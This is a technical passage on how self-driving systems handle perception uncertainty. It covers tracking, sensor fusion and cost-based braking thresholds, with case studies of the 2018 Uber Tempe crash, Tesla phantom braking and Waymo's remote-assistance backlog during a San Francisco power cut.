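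The tracker can store a probability for each class too. The dark shape on the road at night had scores of 0.35 for pedestrian, 0.19 for cyclist and 0.47 for debris. Suppose the next frame gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. If the classes were equally common in training and the frames are independent, the tracker multiplies the two scores for each class and rescales the products to add up to 1. This gives 0.54 for pedestrian, 0.17 for cyclist and 0.29 for debris. A tracker that kept only the top label would have switched from "debris" to "pedestrian" with no record that both were plausible throughout.

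An object's class affects how it is likely to move, but its past positions remain useful when the label changes. The tracker in *Integrated Gaussian Processes for Robust and Adaptive Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) calculates a separate motion prediction for each class an object might belong to. For the dark shape, it could keep one prediction for a pedestrian and another for a cyclist until later frames made one class more likely.

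Positions also need combining. The usual method is a Kalman filter, which predicts where an object should be and then adjusts the prediction towards the new measurement. The size of the adjustment depends on the variances:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

*K* = variance of prediction / (variance of prediction + variance of measurement)

If the filter predicts a distance of 30 metres with a standard deviation of 2, and the detector measures 34 metres with a standard deviation of 4, the Kalman gain *K* is 0.2 and the new estimate is 30.8 metres. The confidence score doesn't give the measurement variance, so *UTrack* (2024) estimates it from the spread of the duplicate boxes around each object.

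### Keeping low-scoring detections

Most trackers receive only boxes that score above a threshold such as 0.5. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1 as someone else walks in front of them. The detector still draws a box each time, but the threshold removes the last two and the track disappears.

ByteTrack matches boxes to tracks in two steps. It first predicts where each tracked object should be and matches the boxes scoring above a threshold, normally 0.6, to those predictions. It then tries to match the remaining tracks to the low-scoring boxes, using only the overlap between the predicted and detected boxes, because a half-hidden or blurred person is hard to recognise by appearance. The tracker deletes low-scoring boxes that match no track. A track that still has no match stays in memory for 30 frames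 in case the object reappears.

The odds rule explains why this works. Suppose a weak detection is only 1.5 times as likely when a real object is present as when none is. If a track already gives a 90% chance of a pedestrian, the detection raises that chance to 93%, while on an apparently empty patch of road it raises a 1% chance to only 1.5%.

On videos of pedestrians, Zhang and colleagues compared ByteTrack with SORT, an earlier tracker that matches boxes only once. With ByteTrack, identity switches fell from 291 to 159, and tracking accuracy, which drops with each missed object, false object or switched identity, rose from 74.6% to 76.6%. The low-scoring boxes that ByteTrack kept included notably more correct detections than false ones, even in videos where most low-scoring boxes were false.

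The results on driving videos from BDD100K are harder to interpret. Accuracy averaged over the classes rose from 30.9% to 39.4%, but identity switches nearly tripled, from 10,067 to 27,902. Zhang and colleagues had also stopped using the Kalman filter on these videos, so the gain doesn't come from the second matching step alone. The filter failed in driving scenes, and positions in this dataset are hard to predict because the camera moves a lot and the labels have a low frame rate. When they used appearance for the first matching step, accuracy reached 45.5% and switches fell to 9,140.

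The survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) describes ByteTrack and its derivatives as central to the best current trackers. *ByteTrackV2* (2023) applies the same two steps to tracking in three dimensions. Both versions start new tracks only from high-scoring boxes, so a pedestrian who scores 0.4 in every frame never gets a track, even though ten such detections might together be strong evidence. A tracker that updated existence probabilities from every box could start one, but it would also follow many more false candidates.

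### Combining camera, radar and lidar

The odds rule works the same way for different sensors. If a camera detection has a likelihood ratio of 4, a radar detection 5 and a lidar detection 10, all three multiply the odds by 200. An obstacle with a prior probability of 0.01 has a probability of 0.67 after a single round of measurements.

This calculation again assumes independent errors, which is more plausible for different sensors than for successive camera frames. A shadow can cause a false camera detection but doesn't reflect laser pulses. Still, a cloud of steam may cause false detections by both camera and lidar, and thick fog can make both miss a pedestrian. Software design can also link their errors. If the camera network examines only the places where lidar has found something, a lidar miss causes a camera miss. If the camera added no information to the lidar in the example, the combined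 ratio would be 50 and the probability 0.34.

When sensors disagree, the weight of a missed detection depends on how reliably the sensor detects that type of object. Suppose a radar detects half of all pedestrians and 98% of lorries, and gives a false return in 10% of empty places. If it detects nothing, the odds that a pedestrian is present are multiplied by 0.56, but the odds that a lorry is present are multiplied by 0.02. A rule that required every sensor to agree would therefore discard many real pedestrians.

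Practical systems may use simpler rules. The tracker in *Deep Learning-Based Robust Multi-Object Tracking via Fusion of mmWave Radar and Camera* (2024) gives each object a visibility score, which measures how consistently the system has detected and tracked it. The tracker deletes an object's track if its score falls below 60%.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

The fatal Uber crash of 2018 shows how much can depend on what software keeps from earlier frames. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). On the evening of 18 March, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software was travelling at about 71 km/h on a lit road in Tempe, Arizona. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds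 before impact, when she was about 107 metres away.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
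| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software predicted each object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software discarded the evidence of that movement with each new label and predicted either that she would stay still or that she would travel along a lane.

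The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even with that label, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it didn't assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from crosswalks. It could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured movement, but only if the label stayed the same. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system combined its sensor data using a priority scheme that favoured some tracking methods over others and accounted for how recent each observation was.

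At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and avoiding her required harder braking than the software allowed. It then suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it added this delay because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres.

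When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It was designed not to brake hard if that would only reduce the force of a collision it couldn't avoid. The car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

The operator was supposed to watch the road and intervene, but her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked only after it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and act to prevent the crash.

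### What better use of uncertainty could have changed

*Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles by Quantifying Uncertainties* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites the crash as an example of planning software that relies on perception without a measure of its uncertainty. The changing labels support this. Software that had kept probabilities for several classes, and a possible path for each, could have allowed for the object crossing. It could also have slowed the car because the label kept changing. The label began to alternate 3.8 seconds before impact, when the car was about 72 metres away. Braking gently at 3 m/s² from then would have stopped the car in about 67 metres.

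That calculation relies on hindsight, since a car that braked for every unstable label might brake needlessly many times a day. Keeping the woman's past positions would have been a more targeted fix, because they showed her moving towards the car's lane however the software labelled her. Uber made this change after the crash. In the company's own simulation, the new software recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked early enough to avoid her. But Uber had made other changes too, including allowing the software to consider that a pedestrian might intend to cross away from a crosswalk, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping her past positions helped.

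More certainty that an object existed would have made little difference, because the system tracked her until the crash. There is also no evidence that calibrated scores would have prevented the crash. The NTSB timeline gives labels and predicted paths but no confidence scores, so it can't show whether the scores were misleading.

Better probabilities wouldn't have removed the one-second delay or the rule against braking to soften a collision. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

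The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it rarely checked the videos of its operators. Even an alert 3.8 seconds before impact might have come too late for someone watching a phone. The NTSB estimated that full braking had to begin about two seconds before impact to stop the car in time, which would have left the operator about 1.8 seconds to look up, recognise the danger and brake.

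## Choosing when to brake or slow down

Uber delayed braking by a second because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The delay implies a judgement about how bad needless braking is compared with hitting somebody. Engineers can make that judgement explicit by giving each error a numerical penalty, and the penalties then determine the confidence threshold for braking.

### A threshold set by costs

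Let *p* be the probability that there is an obstacle in the car's path. C_brake is the cost of braking for nothing, and C_miss is the cost of failing to brake for a real obstacle. If the car brakes, its expected cost (the average over many such cases) is (1 − *p*) × C_brake. If it doesn't, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Braking is therefore the better choice when

*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_brake

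which rearranges to

*p* > C_brake / (C_brake + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as needless braking, the threshold for braking is 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives this rule for any yes-or-no decision and points out that acting on the less likely possibility can be right, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

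A threshold of 0.5 is right only if a needless stop is as bad as hitting a person. If a needless stop has a cost of 1, hitting a person has a cost of 99, and the probability that a person is in the way is 0.4, braking has an expected cost of 0.6 and not braking has one of 39.6, yet a car with a threshold of 0.5 would drive on. Hosseini Azad and Baradaran Shokouhi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Thresholds and Domain-Specific Benchmarks for Explainable Multi-Task Classification*, say that most networks that output driving actions with reasons for them use a fixed threshold, typically 0.5. They searched for better thresholds by maximising F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and weights false positives and false negatives equally. Object detectors also ignore the difference in costs by default, according to *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024).

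The harm from a wrong decision changes with the scene. On an empty road, the harm from needless braking might be only 0.2, which lowers the threshold to 0.002. With a lorry close behind, it might be 5, which raises the threshold to 0.05. In Elkan's general version, each value is the harm from the wrong decision minus the harm from the right one in the same situation, so C_miss is the harm that braking would prevent. Braking that cuts the speed of an impact from 50 to 20 km/h still prevents a great deal of harm. Uber treated that benefit as zero when it ruled out braking hard just to soften a collision.

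The rule also needs a real probability for the road the car is on, not a raw score. The earlier example of a car that meets 100 pedestrians shows why. The table gives the total penalty for the car's errors if a miss counts as 99 and needless braking counts as 1, first with 900 harmless things on the road and then with 99,900.

| Threshold on the score | Cost with 900 harmless things | Cost with 99,900 harmless things |
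|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 288 | 10,188 |
| 0.5 | 621 | 3,591 |
| 0.8 | 2,083 | 2,523 |

The best of the three thresholds is 0.3 on the first road and 0.8 on the second, although each type of error is weighted the same on both roads. On the second road, only about 0.6% of the things that score between 0.5 and 0.8 are pedestrians. That is a probability of about 0.006, which is below the threshold of 0.01 for braking hard. If an engineer applied the 0.01 threshold directly to the scores, the car would brake for almost everything.

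### Why a car can't brake for every 1% suspicion

Even with correct probabilities, a threshold of 0.01 on hard braking would make a car undriveable. In an hour of town driving, a car might meet 300 shapes that briefly have a probability just above 0.01 of being real obstacles. It would brake hard for all of them, and only about three would be real. The rule gives this result because it assumes the car must decide at once and can only brake hard or do nothing. But the next image arrives within a fraction of a second, and a slightly closer view is often enough to identify a shadow.

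A braking rule that responds to most impending collisions can also brake often when there is no danger. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), a report on an entry in a simulated driving contest, describes a camera-based rule that its developers tested on recordings of simulated drives. An early version would have started braking at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions, but it would also have braked needlessly in 29 of 46 drives without incident. The contest hardly penalised needless braking, because a car kept its score if another car hit it from behind, and it got full credit for progress after covering 80% of the reference distance. A rule tuned to win such a contest would probably brake too often for a real road with traffic behind.

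*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes the opposite choice, a last-resort brake that backs up the main driving software. In trials with something crossing the car's path, it braked needlessly in 1.1% of 71,497 cases without a collision, but failed to brake in about 24% of the collisions that braking could have avoided. Its designers accept these misses because they expect the main software to handle anything that has been visible for longer.

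A low threshold may work better for one part of a system than for the whole. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) uses a camera to confirm obstacles that radar has already found. A threshold of 0.080 gave a better F1, but the developers chose 0.025 because it confirmed 99.4% of the real obstacles. Roughly 77% of the confirmations were correct by day, but only 27% were correct in the evening, when street lights and reflective surfaces triggered the camera check. A car that braked hard on every confirmation would have been wrong nearly three times out of four in the evening, though the test had only 92 evening cases.

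### Braking in stages

A car can carry on, lift off the accelerator, bring the brake pads close to the discs, brake gently or brake hard. Lifting off also lengthens the gap to any vehicle ahead, and bringing the pads close makes later braking take effect sooner. The cost rule extends to all of these actions. For each one, the planner adds the cost if nothing is there, weighted by 1 − *p*, to the cost if the obstacle is real, weighted by *p*, and chooses the action with the lowest total. The costs below are invented, for a shape far enough ahead that gentle braking would usually suffice.

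| Action | Cost if nothing is there | Cost if the obstacle is real | Best choice when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 99 | below 0.00025 |
| Lift off and ready the brakes | 0.01 | 59 | 0.00025 to 0.0018 |
| Brake gently | 0.1 | 9 | 0.0018 to 0.09 |
| Brake hard | 1 | 0 | above 0.09 |

The penalties for carrying on and braking hard are the same as before, but the threshold for braking hard has risen from 0.01 to 0.09 because gentle braking prevents most of the harm and carries a tenth of the penalty of braking hard. The car responds to lower probabilities of danger than it did under the yes-or-no rule, but it brakes hard less often.

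Gentle braking prevents less harm as the car gets closer. A car at 50 km/h needs a deceleration of 1.6 m/s² to stop within 60 metres, but 3.9 m/s² to stop within 25 metres and 6.9 m/s² to stop within 14, which is close to a full emergency stop. If gentle braking leaves a loss of 79 instead of 9, the probability threshold for braking hard drops to about 0.011. The car should therefore brake gently for a shape with a probability of 0.03 at a distance, and brake hard for it close up.

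*Vision Zero* (2019) uses the same reasoning to argue for a new kind of braking system. Automatic emergency braking acts abruptly in the last seconds before a crash, so manufacturers tune it for extremely few false positives and accept more misses. A system that brakes earlier and more smoothly does less harm when it brakes unnecessarily, so its designers can choose a lower threshold. The paper promotes its own proposal, but the case for a lower threshold follows directly from the cost rule.

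Braking stages can also depend on distance alone. *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (2023) describes a simulation in which a car detected a crossing pedestrian 55 metres ahead. Its software starts braking at 67.6 metres, so the car braked at 4 m/s². The software also set a shorter distance for harder braking, initially 41.1 metres, and recalculated it as the car slowed. When the remaining gap matched that distance, the car increased its braking to 7 m/s² and stopped in time. The software treated the pedestrian as certain, so the simulation did not test how hard to brake when a detection is doubtful.

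Railway engineers have proposed separate thresholds for braking and sounding the horn. According to *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023), one project suggested that an automatic train should make at most one false emergency stop in 10,000 hours. The horn could have a much lower threshold because sounding it needlessly doesn't delay other trains, although people living near the line would object if it happened too often.

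### Slowing down to see better

Slowing down also gives the perception software more time to identify an object. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and the software detects an uncertain shape 40 metres ahead. A hard stop takes about 14 metres, so the software has 1.9 seconds to decide whether to brake hard. If the car first slows gently to 30 km/h, a hard stop takes only 5 metres. The software then has 3.6 seconds in total, and the car gets much closer to the shape before the decision is due. If the shape turns out to be a shadow, slowing down has delayed the car by less than two seconds.

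*Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, says that many planners treat perception as a fixed input, and recommends that they consider which movements would give the sensors a better view. For example, a car approaching a parked van could move away from the van within its lane so that its camera sees a pedestrian behind the van sooner.

A better view is worth getting only if it could change what the car does. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) applies this idea in a system that uses simulation to estimate how much the best plan would improve if the car resolved a particular doubt. If a shape is either a pedestrian or a cyclist, and the car has to stop in both cases, the doubt doesn't matter for that decision. The cost rule limits the value of looking again. Suppose braking needlessly has a cost of 1 and failing to brake when necessary has a cost of 99.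 If the probability that braking is necessary is 0.05, a yes-or-no rule brakes at an expected cost of 0.95, so a second look can reduce the expected cost by at most 0.95. If the probability is 0.0001, the rule carries on at an expected cost of about 0.01, and a second look can reduce it by no more than that.

### Planners that weigh or cap risk

A planner has to choose among thousands of possible paths and speeds. It can minimise the expected loss, or it can cap the probability of a collision and choose the best plan below the cap. A worst-case planner ignores the probabilities and chooses a plan that is safe under every possibility on its list.

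Caps on collision probability are hard to set. If a cap of 1 in 10,000 applies to each second of driving and the planner uses all of it, the car will average 0.36 collisions an hour. A simple cap also treats clipping a traffic cone the same as hitting a person. And the planner can keep to the cap only if its model of sensing errors is right. *Enhanced Probabilistic Collision Detection for Motion Planning Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2025) tested this on a robot arm whose planner had a cap of 5%. When the planner allowed for errors in the positions of objects but not in their orientation, the arm's collision probability in simulation was above 5%.

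Worst-case planning avoids this dependence on probabilities, but it makes a car timid. If the planner assumes that every pedestrian on the pavement might step out, the car has to be ready to stop for each of them. Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026), in *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, developed a planner that keeps the ability to stop without driving as if everyone were about to cross. It plans one movement for the next second and then a separate branch for each possibility, such as "the first pedestrian crosses" or "nobody crosses". With a probability *p*ᵢ and a driving cost *c*ᵢ for each of *n* branches, the planner minimises

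*p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*c*ₙ

but it accepts only plans that avoid a collision on every branch, however unlikely the branch is. The probabilities affect how smoothly and quickly the car drives, while the requirement to be able to stop doesn't depend on them. In one example, a car at 48 km/h approaches three pedestrians who each have a 15% chance of crossing, which leaves a 61% chance of a clear road. The car brakes moderately during the shared second, just enough that it could still stop for any of the three. The worst-case planner brakes much harder.

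Phiquepal and Toussaint compared the planners in 30-minute simulated drives. The table gives average speeds in km/h, including those of an ideal planner that had advance information on who would cross.

| Pedestrians per km | Share who cross | Worst-case planner | Branching planner | Ideal planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 28 | 39 | 45 |
| 80 | 1% | 18 | 31 | 45 |
| 80 | 25% | 10 | 14 | 15 |

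The branching planner helps most when crossings are rare, because the worst-case planner then slows for many people who stay on the pavement. When a quarter of the pedestrians cross, caution is usually justified and even the ideal planner drives slowly.

Planning with more branches takes more computing time. With 80 pedestrians per kilometre, five branches took about 20 milliseconds per plan, compared with 4 for the worst-case planner. Both fit easily into a 100-millisecond cycle, but the number of branches can grow quickly. In a second test, the car had to steer around obstacles that might not exist, and *n* doubtful obstacles made 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024 for ten. A planner can group similar possibilities to limit this. In the pedestrian test where 1% of pedestrians crossed, two branches gave most of the improvement that five did.

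The second test resembles the problem of false detections. The car met about 900 possible obstacles, and in one version 90% of them were false. The branching planner avoided all the real ones. It also closed 65% of the gap in driving cost between a planner that treated every detection as real and the ideal planner.

These simulations favoured the method because the simulated perception software supplied a probability for every pedestrian and obstacle. The planner also treated all uncertainty as resolved after one second, and it can't create a branch for a pedestrian the detector has missed.

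### A racing car that slows when unsure

*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a real driverless racing car built for a student competition. The car's normal software uses a camera and lidar to find the traffic cones that mark the edges of the track, then plans a path and requests a speed. The researchers added a second network that looks at the camera image and classifies the track ahead as straight or as an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right, which makes seven classes. It is a random-set network, which, as described earlier, can assign weight to groups of classes.

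The researchers collected 1,187 images at the Silverstone circuit and at university test facilities. They kept 184 of the 919 images of ordinary track for testing. The other 268 images showed fallen cones, randomly placed cones or confusing junctions, and none were used in training. The random-set network classified 75.5% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 67.9% for a standard convolutional network and 56.5% for a Bayesian one. Most errors confused neighbouring classes, such as easy and medium turns in the same direction. The random-set network's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, was clearly higher on the 268 confusing images.

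The software then reduced the requested speed according to the entropy. The values only make sense in bits (base-2 logarithms), where the maximum for seven classes is 2.81.

| Entropy | Speed allowed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% of the request |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | Throttle cut |

On a normal course, the car kept close to the requested speed for the first 35 seconds, then slowed briefly in more complicated turns and later almost stopped a few times. On a course with fallen and randomly placed cones, the entropy often rose above 2.6 and the car stayed well below the requested speed. The network's uncertainty therefore changed how a real car drove, which few studies of these methods have shown.

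Manchingal and colleagues don't show whether slowing down made the car safer. They report the requested and adjusted speeds, but not lap times or how often the car left the track with and without the slowdowns. They also didn't test whether one of the other networks, or a simple rule such as slowing for every turn, would have done as well on the track.

A more basic weakness of the speed tiers is that entropy doesn't show which classes the network is unsure between. An entropy of 2.2 bits corresponds to an even split among four or five of the seven classes. An even split between a straight and a hard left turn would give only 1 bit, so the car would keep its full speed, although those two layouts require very different speeds. An even split between an easy and a medium left turn would give the same entropy, but a mistake there would matter far less. A rule based on expected loss would treat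 the two cases differently. Cutting the throttle whenever the network is uncertain is reasonable on a closed track, but it could be dangerous on a motorway.

### Phantom braking in 695,000 Teslas

The best-documented case of needless slowing causing problems on public roads is probably what drivers called "phantom braking". NHTSA opened an inquiry into it in February 2022, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) says that drivers described rapid deceleration at highway speeds, without warning and often several times in one drive.

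The inquiry eventually covered 695,000 cars. By the time NHTSA closed the case, it had received 1,182 complaints and Tesla had 25,731 reports, according to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2026). The closing document is dated 29 June 2026, and NHTSA announced the decision on 2 July (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). The unexpected braking occurred with adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving switched on, and was separate from automatic emergency braking.

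The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds. That is a deceleration of about 1.5 m/s² in the mildest case and close to 9 m/s², as hard as an emergency stop, in the most severe. Drivers saw no vehicle in their lane that could have caused the braking, and many reported sunshine and shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override it. The cars stayed in their lanes and didn't come to a complete stop, and NHTSA identified no collisions or injuries.

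NHTSA closed the inquiry because the hazard appeared low and incidents had become rare. Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency also decided that the gap between the cars and the vehicles behind them hadn't shrunk enough to cause a collision. It stated that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

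For the cost rule, the absence of crashes suggests that moderate needless slowing adds little danger, at least when an attentive driver can override it, which isn't possible in a driverless car. The complaints show another harm, since people frightened by their car may stop using a feature even if it never causes a crash. But complaints can't be used to calculate the rate of false positives, because nobody knows how many drivers experienced the problem without reporting it, and NHTSA noted that the complaints coincided with a recall, media coverage and the opening of the inquiry.

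The causes are also uncertain. Some of Tesla's data coincided with its switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, which could have removed a check on false camera detections. NHTSA didn't say in its closing document whether Tesla fixed the problem by improving perception or by making the car less ready to brake. The second change would have caused more misses, and NHTSA has separately asked about tuning against false positives.

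### Asking a remote person

A driverless car that is unsure can ask a person at a control centre. This suits a car that has stopped at a confusing junction, but an answer would take too long if a pedestrian stepped out 40 metres ahead. Suppose the penalty is 99 for driving on when it is unsafe, 1 for waiting when it is safe, and 0.2 for the delay of asking a person who always answers correctly. If *p* is now the probability that driving on is unsafe, asking has the lowest expected penalty when *p* is between 0.002 and 0.8. If a long queue raises the penalty for asking to 0.8, the range shrinks to between 0.008 and 0.2.

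Queues form when many cars request help at once because their confidence scores are low. A centre that can answer 100 requests a minute can easily handle 20. If a citywide problem raises the number to 120, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes six minutes to reach the front.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo's own account, says that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests for confirmation rose sharply and created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to congestion in some cases. Waymo paused its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and brought them back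 to its depots in stages.

Independent reports confirm the disruption. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes cars that froze mid-ride and videos of several stopped in the street with hazard lights flashing. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut knocked out cellular networks, which Waymo's account doesn't mention. Some cars may therefore have been unable to reach anyone, in which case more staff wouldn't have helped them. Waymo doesn't say how many requests its cars made, how long they waited or how many got stuck, so we can't calculate a success rate from the figure of 7,000 crossings. It also doesn't say whether a low confidence score triggers a request.

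Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars on the road, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Its remedy is to tell the cars about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes sense because a dark signal is strange on a normal day but expected during a power cut, and an outage report lets every car adjust for that without sending a separate request. Better information may not solve a problem raised in a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking one another, so staff who deal with each car separately might not be able to clear the jam.

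### Probabilities too small to check

All these methods multiply a small probability by a large penalty, and critics can fairly object that nobody can verify the probability. To check a score of 0.01, engineers might collect 1,000 labelled cases with that score. If the score is accurate, they would expect ten real obstacles, but anything from 4 to 16 would be unsurprising. If a miss is 9,999 times as bad as needless braking, the braking threshold is 0.0001, and checking a score that low with the same relative precision requires 100,000 cases. Fog, darkness and each class of object need separate checks.

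Samples of rare cases are often far smaller than this, even in large tests. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* tested the last-resort brake behind a braking vehicle, and the brake missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. But the test included just 18 cases in which it shouldn't have braked, and it braked in four of them. The true rate of needless braking could be anywhere from about 6% to 48%, and the paper calls the sample thin.

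The relative harm of a missed collision and a false alarm is no easier to agree on. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) suggests, as an example, that a missed collision might be ten times as bad as a false alarm. That gives a threshold of 0.09, nine times the threshold for a ratio of 99.

Every fixed threshold on a probability implies a ratio, so engineers can't avoid choosing one. But the objection does mean that they shouldn't treat the formula's output as exact, and there are ways to rely on it less. Elkan discusses a type of classifier whose probabilities are too extreme but which usually ranks cases in the right order. He recommends finding the best threshold on the scores by experiment instead of calculating it. For a car, engineers would add up the harm from misses and needless braking on recorded drives at each possible threshold, then choose the threshold with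 the least total harm. They would then need to get only one number right instead of every probability, but the recordings must contain enough real obstacles with scores near the threshold.

Braking in stages also makes errors in the estimated probability less serious. Suppose the true probability of an obstacle is 0.05 but the software estimates 0.005. Under the yes-or-no rule with costs of 1 and 99, the car doesn't brake, and its expected cost is 4.95 instead of the 0.95 it would be with braking. With the four actions in the earlier table, gentle braking is the best choice at both probabilities, so the error doesn't change what the car does. This works only while the car is far enough from the possible obstacle for gentle braking to be useful.

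Phiquepal and Toussaint's planner goes further, because its ability to stop doesn't depend on the probabilities. If they are wrong, the car brakes too much or too little at first, but it can still stop for every pedestrian on its list. Including every faint detection would make the car drive as cautiously as it would with the worst-case planner, so someone still has to set a threshold for the list, and the planner doesn't protect pedestrians who score below it.

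## Networks that go straight from camera to steering

The braking rules described so far all start from a list of possible objects, each with a probability. An end-to-end network, which turns camera images into a planned path or a steering command, may have no such list. To avoid a pedestrian, the network must have some trace of the pedestrian in its internal numbers, but none of those numbers has to be the probability that a pedestrian is there. Engineers can always see the network's output, and the kind of confidence they can get from it depends on the output's form.

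### Commands, paths and tokens

The simplest output is a single command with no confidence score. Amini, Soleimany and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control*, trained a network whose last layer has one unit, which outputs how tightly the car should turn. Training on squared error pushes the output towards the average of what drivers did in similar scenes, which can be the worst choice. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an obstacle in the middle of the road. If steering left and right are equally likely, the average command aims the car straight at the obstacle.

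Other networks avoid averaging by giving a probability to each path on a list. VADv2 uses 4,096 fixed paths, according to *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025). *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025) trains on 16,384. With lists this long, a low top score is weak evidence that the network is unsure. If 50 nearly identical paths to the left of a parked van share a probability of 0.90 equally, each gets only 0.018. Engineers have to add up the probabilities of similar paths before the number is useful, just as they had to add the pedestrian and cyclist scores for the dark shape. *WZPlanner* (2026), a planner for roadworks, instead outputs a set of distinct paths with probabilities. When a scene allows two options, it keeps both, and a route planner can then choose between them.

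A diffusion network starts from random numbers and refines them in steps into a path, so different random numbers can lead to different paths. Wintel and colleagues' network generates 128 paths from each set of camera and lidar data, about 29 times a second. Each path has eight points covering the next two seconds. The paths have no scores, so the only sign of uncertainty is how much they differ.

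Vision-language-action (VLA) models are built on language models and usually output text about the scene as well as a path. Some, such as AutoVLA, produce the path as a sequence of action tokens, choosing one small movement at a time from a fixed list. The probability of the whole path is the product of the token probabilities. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, even if the alternatives would have changed the car's position by only a few centimetres.

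### Why a wide spread isn't the same as danger

Most of these networks learn by imitation, which means they are trained to match the path a recorded driver took. If the loss is a proper scoring rule, a network minimizes its expected loss by giving each path a probability equal to the share of drivers who would take it in that scene. A perfectly calibrated 0.5 therefore means that half of drivers would take that path, and does not measure the chance of a crash.

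Suppose a van is parked in the middle of a wide, empty street, and drivers pass it equally often on either side, two metres from its centre line. A network that has learned this well gives each side a probability of 0.5. Its paths have a standard deviation of two metres and the highest possible entropy for two options, yet both paths are safe. Now suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes is standing in the road at night, and nothing in the network responds to her. Recorded drivers almost always drove straight ahead on roads that looked like this one, so all 128 sampled paths run through her and their spread is close to zero.

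*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated failure of this kind. A monitor was set to intervene if the uncertainty in the scores of the candidate paths stayed high for three updates in a row. The uncertainty didn't stay high that long, and the car hit a pedestrian in its lane.

Wintel and colleagues looked at the 100 moments in a simulated test when their network's paths differed most in speed. In 83 of them, the car was interacting with other road users, often at junctions or while changing lanes. Only seven involved a collision, and 17 had no visible cause. The large differences in speed mostly occurred where a driver could reasonably either go or wait.

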